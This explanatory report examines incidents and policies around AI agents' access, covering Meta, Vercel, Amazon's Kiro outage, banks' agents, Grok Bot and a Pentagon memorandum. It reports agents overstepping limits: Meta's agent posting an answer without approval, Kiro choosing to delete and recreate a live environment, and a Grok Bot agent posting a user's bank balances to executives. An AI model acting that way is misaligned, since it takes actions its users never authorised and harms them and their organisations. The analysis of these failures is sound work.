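Meta had banned OpenClaw, but it still had a security incident involving an in-house agent in March 2026. A Meta software engineer used the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which cites The Verge. The answer was also wrong. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

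Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled", and told Axios that there was no evidence of any employee having accessed the exposed data. Futurism reports that a spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself. That is true but only partly reassuring, because the agent's permission to post and a colleague's permission to change systems were together enough to cause the exposure. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues that contributed to the exposure, so the bad advice may not have been the only cause.

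The incident differs from the other cases here because the company supplied the agent. A Meta spokesperson compared the agent to OpenClaw running inside a secure development environment. A secure environment didn't prevent the harm, which came from a person believing the agent's forum post. Without permission to post, the agent couldn't have published its answer, though the engineer might have read the same wrong advice and pasted it in by hand. None of the accounts mentions an attacker or suggests that pressure from competitors played a part.

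### How one grant led to Vercel's customers

Marta's "allow all" click was hypothetical, but a Vercel employee made much the same choice. Vercel's customers store settings called environment variables on its platform, and these often include the passwords and keys that their apps use to reach databases and other services. According to Vercel (2026) and *Security Update* (2026), a statement by the AI company Context.ai, the attacker got in through a permission that a Vercel employee had given to a Context.ai product. Trend Micro traces the attack one step further back.

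1. **The infection.** In about February 2026, a program called Lumma Stealer, which steals saved passwords and login sessions, infected Context.ai. This step comes from Trend Micro; neither company mentions it in its statement.
2. **The stolen tokens.** In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud servers. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer and closed the servers. Only in April, with information from Vercel, did it realise that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
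3. **The grant.** Context.ai had launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 for individual consumers. Agents in the suite built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All".
4. **The employee's accounts.** The attacker used the access to take over that employee's Google account at Vercel, and through it the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
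5. **The customers' credentials.** From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive", which is a little misleading because the word refers to a setting that the customer had left off. The values could still be database credentials or signing keys, and Vercel told customers to treat any such secrets as potentially exposed and replace them. Neither company explains how a token for one app led to control of a whole Google account. One guess is that the token could read email, which might have exposed password-reset links.

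Vercel first described the victims as a limited subset of customers, then found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April attack. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Other developers build those packages into their own products, so tampering could have spread the attack much further. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

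The attacker's identity remains unconfirmed. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth hoarding problem*, a vendor's analysis of the breach, mentions someone claiming to be the hacking group ShinyHunters, but Vercel's bulletin names no group.

### Who could have stopped it

Vercel and Context.ai agree on the sequence of events but emphasise different facts. Vercel stresses that the attack originated at a small outside AI tool with hundreds of users across many organisations. Context.ai points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad permissions. Both are probably right, though each company has an interest in emphasising the other's role.

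Several ordinary precautions might have stopped the attack. Vercel could have required an administrator to approve any app that asked for broad access, and the employee could have used a personal account or refused some of the permissions. Context.ai could have cancelled every token when it found the intruder in March, although this would have helped only if the attacker had not already used the Vercel employee's token. Closing the servers was not enough, because a copied token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it. Arcade blames the decades-old practice of letting outside apps store long-lived, broad tokens for all their users in one place. Arcade sells authorisation tools for agents, but its explanation fits both companies' statements.

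According to those statements, a human attacker used the access. Nobody tricked a model with planted text, and no agent pursued an aim of its own. AI was relevant mainly as the reason the employee granted the access. Limiting the permissions would have protected Vercel, but even thorough testing of Context.ai's model for bad behaviour would not have. Limiting permissions is half of vetting, and neither the employee nor Vercel's settings limited them.

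The breach therefore supports the argument's claims that broad access comes early and stays in force, but it provides almost no evidence about what a misaligned model would learn from such access. Vercel said that the attacker moved fast and understood its product's programming interface in depth, but a skilled attacker could have learned the interface beforehand from Vercel's public documentation, rather than gaining institutional knowledge from an employee's mailbox.

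Vercel's experience also suggests that a company may not notice when its agents get broad access, even if the access is recorded. Google keeps a record of such grants, and Vercel published the Context.ai app's identifier so that other administrators could search for it, but an administrator who has never heard of the app has no particular reason to search. Neither company mentions a rival or a deadline, and the employee may just have wanted help with some slides.

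In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, the company behind the sales chatbot Drift, and used its trusted connections to enter hundreds of customers' systems. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security company Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the Vercel breach worked the same way. The two breaches differed greatly in scale and in how the access was first granted. Drift was business software that companies had bought and connected on purpose, so a rule against unapproved tools would not have protected them.

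## Amazon's coding agents and the December 2025 outage

Senior managers at Amazon picked the AI tool Kiro and then tracked how many engineers used it, whereas at Vercel an employee picked the tool that let the attacker in. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. The Financial Times later linked it to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies. Amazon blames the outage on a person's permissions. There is good evidence of both competitive pressure and a missing safeguard, but much less evidence that the pressure led to the missing safeguard.

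### The push to use Kiro

In November 2025, an internal Amazon memo called Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool". Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, and Dave Treadwell, who oversees the technology behind Amazon's retail site, signed the memo. They wrote that Amazon would keep supporting the tools its engineers already used but did not plan to support additional tools from outside companies. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) first reported the memo, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed it.

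Amazon recommended Kiro without making it compulsory, but other rules also favored it. Teams needed formal approval to use outside coding tools on live products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Slashdot reports that about 1,500 employees backed the formal adoption of Anthropic's Claude Code in an internal forum thread. Amazon said it had no explicit ban on Claude Code, only stricter requirements for using it on the live systems that customers rely on. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so the argument was largely about the software around the model.

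Amazon had a commercial reason to care which tool its engineers used, because it sells Kiro by subscription. Reuters describes the company as fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI tools. According to the memo, Amazon also uses its engineers' feedback to "aggressively improve" its products. This is much better evidence of competitive pressure than the surveys, but it concerns which agent engineers used, not how much access the agent got.

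The usage target appears in accounts published after the Reuters report, which doesn't mention it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. The Miami Herald describes the target as more than 80% of developers using AI tools each week, which could include tools other than Kiro. Neither account gives a date for the target. Amazon says roughly 70% of its software engineers used Kiro at least once in January 2026. Weekly use that month can't have been higher, so if the target covered only Kiro, Amazon was still missing it a month after the outage.

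Amazon's retail division has a separate goal of getting 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native practices", and about 60% had done so by February, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). The division expects at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold this year.

Amazon uses an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees use AI tools, according to The Information. The Asia Business Daily's *How Much Are You Using Our AI?* reports that Amazon factors AI use into staff evaluations, but Fortune reported in May 2026 that it was not supposed to count in performance reviews. Employees still worried about managers watching their usage, Fortune found, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Some employees ran meaningless tasks through agents to raise their scores, the Miami Herald reports,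 and Amazon switched to a measure based on AI-assisted code that ships. Amazon had seen this risk, as an internal document on its AI metrics cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can distort behaviour once it becomes a target, according to People Matters.

### What happened in December

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the outage. In mid-December, AWS engineers let the coding agent Kiro make "certain changes" to a system that customers use. Kiro concluded that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

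The agent's exact task isn't public. A senior AWS employee, describing two outages together, told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which sounds like a repair. An environment is the servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Deleting a broken environment and rebuilding it can be sensible on a test system nobody is using, but on a live system customers may have to wait until the rebuild finishes.

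Kiro could do this because AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Amazon says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so the agent had them too. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions, as Microsoft does with apps that act for a user, doesn't help when those permissions are too broad. An engineer might hold an excessive permission for years without noticing it, but an agent trying to fix a fault may use it the first time it looks helpful. Baron's survey found that many other companies also run agents under a person's identity.

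Two approvals could have stopped the deletion. One is the user's authorisation, which Kiro prompts for by default before each action. Users can change which actions require it, and it isn't clear whether this engineer had turned the prompt off or approved the deletion. The prompt also goes to the person who gave Kiro the job, who may be no more likely than the agent to notice that something is wrong.

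The other is peer review. According to the Financial Times, a second person would normally have had to approve a change like this, but the engineers in both incidents could proceed without that approval. Nobody has publicly explained why. A plausible explanation is that AWS expected peer review but its systems didn't enforce it for everyone with access to production. This fits with Amazon's decision after the outage to make peer review mandatory for production access.

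Engineers elsewhere were surprised that the access existed. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. Middleton added that such access should probably require peer review, "AI or not".

### User error or AI error

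Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times report. The two accounts compare as follows.

| | Financial Times and its sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let an AI agent make changes on its own | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
| Kiro's action | It deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
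| Extent | A system that customers use | AWS Cost Explorer, in one region in mainland China |
| AI's part | Central to at least two outages | A coincidence |
| Second incident | Involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | Happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |
| Review | No second person had to approve | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |

Both sides therefore accept that an AI tool was involved in a December interruption, that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that mandatory peer review came later. They also seem to agree that the damage was small. The senior employee quoted by the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Cost Explorer only helps customers track their AWS spending, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

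In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place in another part of Amazon. So the newspaper may have named the wrong division, but Amazon did not deny that a second event had happened.

Amazon argues that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, because the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. This is a reasonable point. Ordinary automation can do far more damage. In October 2025, a bug in AWS's automation software caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget.

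The role made the deletion possible, but according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose deletion over a smaller repair. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before wiping a live system. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage required both a bad permission and a bad decision, and "user error" describes only the permission.

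### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

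Treadwell used a weekly operations meeting to examine the failures. A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference beforehand. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) credits CNBC with also reporting the deletion. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion hid an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken one.

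In another rebuttal, Amazon said that none of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The rebuttal covers outages over about a week, while the deleted line described a pattern over several months, so both could be correct.

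The wiki incident resembles the one at Meta, where an employee acted on an agent's bad advice. Limits on what the agent could change would not have helped much, because a person made the change. The agent had access to the company's own documents but still got the answer wrong because it relied on outdated information. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's error spread too far. That is a strange description of an error that began with an AI tool's advice, although better barriers between systems would presumably have limited the damage whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

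Accounts differ most on what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the extra senior reviews as fact and bases its advice to businesses partly on them, though the evidence doesn't establish that Amazon added them.

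Amazon does appear to have tightened approvals. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also describes the reset as temporary and meant to add "controlled friction" to risky changes. If the reset applied to every change, whether or not AI had helped, Amazon's denial could be literally true even though engineers using AI faced more approvals than before.

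Neither set of outages led Amazon to use agents less. By May it had given in to employees who wanted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism. In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) described how thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of code in a new AWS product, a local emulator that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Writing code for an emulator is very different from changing a live AWS service, so the project is little evidence of how much production access Amazon's agents now have.

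### Whether the target caused the missing review

One reason to blame the target is that it seems to have strongly affected how people behaved. Employees who invent pointless work to raise a usage score might also give an agent a job they should do themselves. Roytburg reports that Treadwell, in his note before the March meeting, conceded that Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. Amazon was therefore pressing engineers to use these tools before it had settled how to use them safely. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster sometimes give AI "a bit too much latitude", though he was describing clients and not AWS specifically.

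No public account shows that the engineer involved in December's outage used Kiro to meet the target, or even that the target existed by then. An engineer could also meet a weekly target safely by asking Kiro to write tests or explain old code. People who inflate their scores by giving an agent meaningless tasks also have no need to give it access to a live system.

Developers commonly skip reviewing AI-assisted code. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% said they always check such code before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool and has an interest in low numbers. Even so, Amazon's target probably isn't needed to explain one unreviewed change.

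Layoffs are another possible cause. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing AI on those who remain and then blaming them for failing to supervise it. He also points out that mandatory peer review requires staff to do it. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, does not claim that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusual. The timing only partly supports him. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and the next 16,000 cuts came in January, after the Cost Explorer outage.

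Amazon probably has the records that would settle the question. Its internal review of the outage may record why the engineer chose Kiro and whether the authorisation prompt was on. Access logs should show when the role's permissions became too broad. If that happened before Kiro's launch in July 2025, the target can't have caused it, though it could still be why an agent had the chance to use those permissions. The most damaging evidence would show that managers rejected a proposal to require peer review for agents because it would slow adoption. The employee who called the outages foreseeable may know whether anyone made such a proposal.

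Comparing teams would be more informative than studying any single incident. Amazon's retail division already tracks AI adoption and weekly deployments per engineer across more than 2,100 teams. It could check whether teams under more pressure to adopt AI made more unreviewed changes, or had more outages per change, than similar teams under less pressure. Comparing heavy and light users would not be enough, because the heaviest users may also work on the systems that change most often.

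For now, the most likely explanation is that the push for adoption made it more likely that an agent was doing the work, while the gap in review came from rules written for human engineers. That would be a milder effect than competition shortening vetting, as the argument claims. It could have happened simply because use of Kiro grew faster than Amazon revised the permissions and reviews around it, without anyone at Amazon deciding to skip a safeguard for speed.

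## Agents in banks and personal finance

Amazon could decide for itself how much review its agents needed. At banks, regulators inspect such decisions, and one misdirected payment can cost a lot. Banking is therefore a good place to see whether outside rules make companies vet agents for longer or give them less access. BNY, which holds and moves assets for other financial institutions, gives its agents narrow access, and Goldman Sachs has adopted agents slowly, but it is much harder to show that regulation is the reason. Meanwhile, bank customers have begun connecting their own agents to their accounts, with far fewer checks.

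### BNY's digital employees

By mid-2025, BNY had dozens of AI agents, which it calls "digital employees". Each had its own company login and either fixed weaknesses in code or validated payment instructions. Allwork.Space's *New York Bank Adds AI Digital Employees* (2025) reports that the bank's AI team developed both types within three months.

Each copy of an agent at BNY works inside one team. Leigh-Ann Russell, the bank's chief information officer, said this meant that "no digital employee has broad access to information across the company", according to HR Grapevine (2025). The agents' separate logins also let BNY fit each agent's permissions to its job, whereas Amazon's Kiro had the same permissions as its user.

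In two of the jobs, the agent prepares work and a person approves it. The coding agent finds a flaw, writes a patch and submits it to a manager for approval. A newer agent handles clients' questions about payments. In an example from Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, a funds manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 am New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled. The agent reads the email, judges its urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review.

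Microsoft reports that payment validation checks that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. A person is probably not repeating the whole check in that time, though someone may still approve the result. An agent could check payment instructions without having the power to make payments, but if it wrongly passed a forged instruction, money could still leave the bank.

The three months covered development as well as testing, so the testing alone probably took less. But BNY had been preparing for longer than that. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* says the bank built its AI platform first, then prepared its people, and automated last. According to OpenAI, the platform, Eliza, at first let employees build agents only for their own use. Later, certain teams could share an agent with up to ten colleagues. That cap would limit how many people relied on a badly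 behaved agent, though it wouldn't help the bank detect one.

The agents have since gained more access and grown in number. Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts* reported that they had only logins, but that Russell expected them to get email and perhaps Microsoft Teams, possibly within months. By October 2025 the bank had more than 100 agents, and they had email addresses, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Forrester later counted more than 130 agents. Giving an agent email broadens its access and may also expose it to prompt injection, while adding more agents doesn't broaden any one agent's access.

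Outsiders' descriptions suggest some competition among banks to adopt agents. Axios called BNY's AI strategy among the most aggressive on Wall Street, and Forrester described most banks as racing towards agents. When Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, discussed the agents after an earnings report, the remarks Axios quoted were about whether AI would reduce headcount. Most of the detail about BNY comes from the bank itself or from companies that sell it AI, and none of them has much reason to publicise a failure.

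### Goldman Sachs and Claude

Goldman Sachs has worked with Anthropic on agents for accounting, compliance checks and signing up new clients. Anthropic's engineers had been working inside Goldman's teams for about six months, and Goldman was still testing the agents, according to AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work*. The article draws on an interview with Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer.

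Six months is therefore a minimum, far longer than the few seconds a Vercel employee needed to click "Allow All". But some of that time must have gone into building the agents, and the work is hard to automate because it involves many rules, a lot of data and detailed review. An unregulated company might have needed just as long for the same job.

American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that Goldman pairs its Claude agents with rules systems and human oversight. A rules system is ordinary software that applies fixed conditions, so it can reject an entry that breaks a limit regardless of the agent's reasoning. The information about this pairing comes from the article's summary points, which an AI generated and editors reviewed, so it is weak evidence of who has to approve what.

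Trade accounting and client onboarding mostly involve getting records right, so an agent could do much of this work without permission to move money. It would still need access to sensitive records. An onboarding agent would probably see who owns a client company and which documents the bank found suspicious.

### What FINRA requires and what it advises

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. On 9 December 2025 it published its 2026 oversight report, which discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks include agents acting beyond what the user intended and accidentally disclosing sensitive information. Deschamps Marquis explains in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* that FINRA encourages firms to develop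 supervision specifically for agents.

That encouragement is guidance and creates no new rules, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. FINRA presents the report as a resource to help firms comply with existing rules, which are binding. FINRA describes those rules as "intended to be technologically neutral", as Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. A brokerage that must supervise a certain kind of work must therefore still supervise it when an agent does the work.

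A brokerage's written supervisory procedures set out who checks what. FINRA expects firms to change them where necessary to fit the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). GRC Report adds that FINRA's 2026 examinations will look at how firms manage AI in practice. FINRA's advice on agents creates no new rules, but a firm that ignored it might have to show an examiner how it had complied with existing ones.

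Having to revise their procedures gives firms a reason to think about supervision before they connect an agent, but it leaves them a lot of choice. Suppose a brokerage wants an agent to answer clients' emails. It could have a manager approve every reply, or let the agent send replies and have a manager read a sample each week. The firm would have to revise its procedures either way, but only approving every reply would stop a bad one before it went out.

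FINRA's report also can't have caused BNY's design, because BNY had confined its agents to single teams by mid-2025, about six months before the report came out. Validating payments is ordinary banking work, which bank supervisors oversee rather than FINRA. Older banking rules may well have influenced the design, since banks kept some departments' information separate long before they had agents. BNY would also have had good reasons of its own to limit what a faulty agent could see.

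### Agents that customers bring

A bank can restrict its own agents much more easily than its customers' agents. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan told analysts that it won't let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called such access "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to a CNBC report quoted in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026). An outside agent can still see some data, such as a balance, through a connector like Plaid, which links bank accounts to apps, but it can't send money or pay a bill.

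Nine days later, Axios reported that major US banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Some were attempting actions that seemed independent of the user's instructions, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) also reported that banks had detected personal agents. The claim about independent actions comes from unnamed sources and is hard to check, because a bank can see what an agent does in an account but usually not what the customer asked for. The detections suggest that bans are hard to enforce, since an agent that signs in with the customer's password can look a lot like the customer.

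JPMorgan's refusal is the clearest example here of a bank narrowing an agent's access, but it may be motivated by competition as well as caution. The bank is piloting Smart Cash, its own agent, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money. Keeping other companies' agents out protects both customers and that product. So competition can also lead a company to restrict access when that access would otherwise go to a rival.

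### How Shane Mac's bank balances reached his colleagues

AI developers have been adding official ways to connect bank accounts. ChatGPT gained one in May 2026. It can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, according to *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (MacRumors, 2026). Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, followed in September. By early November Claude could also read bank accounts, but not the user's bank password, mortgage rate or individual retirement account, according to *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026). Three rivals added similar features within six months, which suggests competition but doesn't show that any of them cut its testing short.

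Grok Bot is a set of agents that stay on between tasks. They share one cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal, according to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026). SpaceXAI encourages people to use several at once. In an announcement quoted in Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026), the company said its own staff use a "chief of staff" agent to oversee specialist agents for email, expenses, recruiting and other work.

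Musk promoted the bank connection on 26 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Four days later he promoted a video that presented the Plaid-based finance tools alongside agents that a team can share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, seems to have had his accident the next day.

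*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank Balances* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an account by Mac, who wrote that an agent had posted his personal bank balances "As me" in a Slack channel for his company's executives. The message was a "monthly financial audit" that covered card payments and the septic tank drains for a home gym in his barn. When Mac complained, the agent replied that it would delete the message if it was still up. The story rests on Mac's account and screenshots of that exchange.

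Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to the shared computer. The bank connection let an agent read Mac's balances, and the Slack connection let an agent post under his name. Because both were available on one computer, his bank data could be posted to Slack. Mac might have had sensible reasons for approving each connection, but each consent prompt would normally describe only its own connection, so neither would warn him about the combination.

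Read-only access did not prevent the leak because it limits only what an agent can do to the bank account. A Plaid connection that shows a balance but can't move money would have protected Mac's savings, and there is no sign that he lost any. But it doesn't restrict where an agent can send the balance after reading it. Marta's read-only email agent was fairly safe, assuming it had no other way to send data out, but Mac's agents could send data through Slack.

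Grok Bot was also supposed to have a safeguard at this point. Digital Matters describes its agents as stopping for approval before they send, publish, pay or delete, but Mac's balances still reached the executives. Even when an approval prompt appears, it helps only if the user notices both where the message is going and what it contains.

Separating the connections would have been more reliable. Mac could have kept his bank data on a computer with no work accounts, or let the agents read Slack without posting to it. BNY similarly limits each agent to one team. Its payment-inquiry agent also uses private records and drafts messages to other people, but a manager reviews each draft.

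FINRA had listed accidental disclosure among the risks of agents ten months before Mac's leak, but it supervises brokerages, not companies that sell AI assistants. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* argues that the United States doesn't set a security baseline that an agent must meet before it can access a bank account, or require disclosure of which permissions it may ask for. General consumer protection law still applies, but it mostly helps after something has gone wrong. A bank's supervised agent and an almost unregulated outside one may therefore have access to the same bank balance.

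### Whether regulation made the difference

The most direct evidence of regulation's effect is for extra paperwork, because FINRA expects firms to revise their written procedures where necessary. BNY and JPMorgan give agents narrower access than most of the earlier cases, but Russell and Dimon explained their choices as ways to limit information and risk. Regulation probably contributed by making banks answer for their mistakes, though it may only have reinforced what they already wanted. There is very little evidence that it lengthened vetting. BNY developed its first agents in three months, and there is no unregulated equivalent to compare with Goldman's six months. A better test would compare the same agent doing the same job at a bank and at a lightly regulated payments company.

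BNY still counts against the argument's second step, that organisations in a hurry grant access in bulk. It deployed agents early and quickly by Wall Street's standards, but gave each one access to only a small part of the bank. But if one model runs many of those agents, the limits work only while the copies can't share information. Mac's agents pooled his bank data and his Slack account simply because they were on the same computer.

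## The Pentagon's order to deploy fast and the cyber agencies' warning

The US Department of Defense has published an order telling its staff to accept more risk from AI for the sake of speed, which none of the companies discussed so far has done. The department is competing with foreign militaries such as China's, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the reasoning in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. By mid-April the department's staff had built more than 100,000 agents. About two weeks later, six cyber security agencies, including one within the department, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk work.

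### What Hegseth ordered

In a 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department's flagship projects deploy AI.

Hegseth also required the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying future models, so a supplier that wanted two extra months of testing could lose business to one that didn't.

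Another order requires any office that refuses a CDAO request for data to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. The under secretary can settle the matter or pass it to the deputy secretary. An office that agrees doesn't have to explain its decision, which gives a busy official a reason to agree. The seven-day deadline applies to the justification, not to handing over the data, and the rule doesn't cover requests from individual employees who want data for an agent. The CDAO can order a release only to cleared users with a valid purpose, and only within security guidelines.

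Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not written into law, including tests that the department itself requires. His list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. In a speech that month, he said the department now regarded such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It is unclear which testing rules, if any, the board has waived.

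Managers also have a financial reason to hurry, because future funding for AI projects will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help the mission. According to a critical article in Inkstick, the department measures success by adoption, not by reliability or performance. That criticism is slightly unfair, because an unreliable system should score badly on helping the mission, but usage is much easier to count. Some Amazon employees gave agents pointless tasks to raise their usage scores, and soldiers with a similar target might do the same.

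### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

Hegseth didn't define alignment. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes his sentence and takes the word to mean ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives, which is the usual meaning in AI safety. On this reading, Hegseth was telling commanders to accept some risk of misaligned models because waiting would be worse.

He may have used "imperfect alignment" simply to mean going ahead before every office agrees on the plan. Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for policies that agree with one another, and the sentence just before the disputed one is about cycle times and adoption rates.

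His passage on "responsible AI" suggests another meaning, but it fits the sentence worst. In that passage he rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. If he thinks of alignment as that kind of tuning, he presumably wants less of it, and he would probably not have called imperfect alignment a risk.

The wording doesn't show which meaning he intended, but a 30-day deadline leaves the same amount of time to test for misaligned behaviour either way.

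### How quickly the models arrived

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). That is nearly twice the 30-day limit, although users had already worked with a preview version for several weeks.

ChatGPT took much longer to deploy. The Department of War announced a partnership with OpenAI in February, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, but staff could not use ChatGPT on the platform until 31 August. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing came first. Hegseth had said in January that Grok would go live later that month, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it arrived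 on the same day as ChatGPT, seven months late.

Contracts and engineering also cause delays, so testing may not account for all of that time. A contract dispute kept Claude off the platform altogether, because the department would not accept the limits Anthropic wanted on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Still, the department spent months on security tests, so it had not given up on vetting. The memorandum is much better evidence of pressure to deploy quickly than of shorter testing.

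### More than 100,000 agents

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, a month before the memorandum. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on computers across the department, and people in at least one senior army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Hegseth told everyone to start using the platform immediately. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later said the rules on using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

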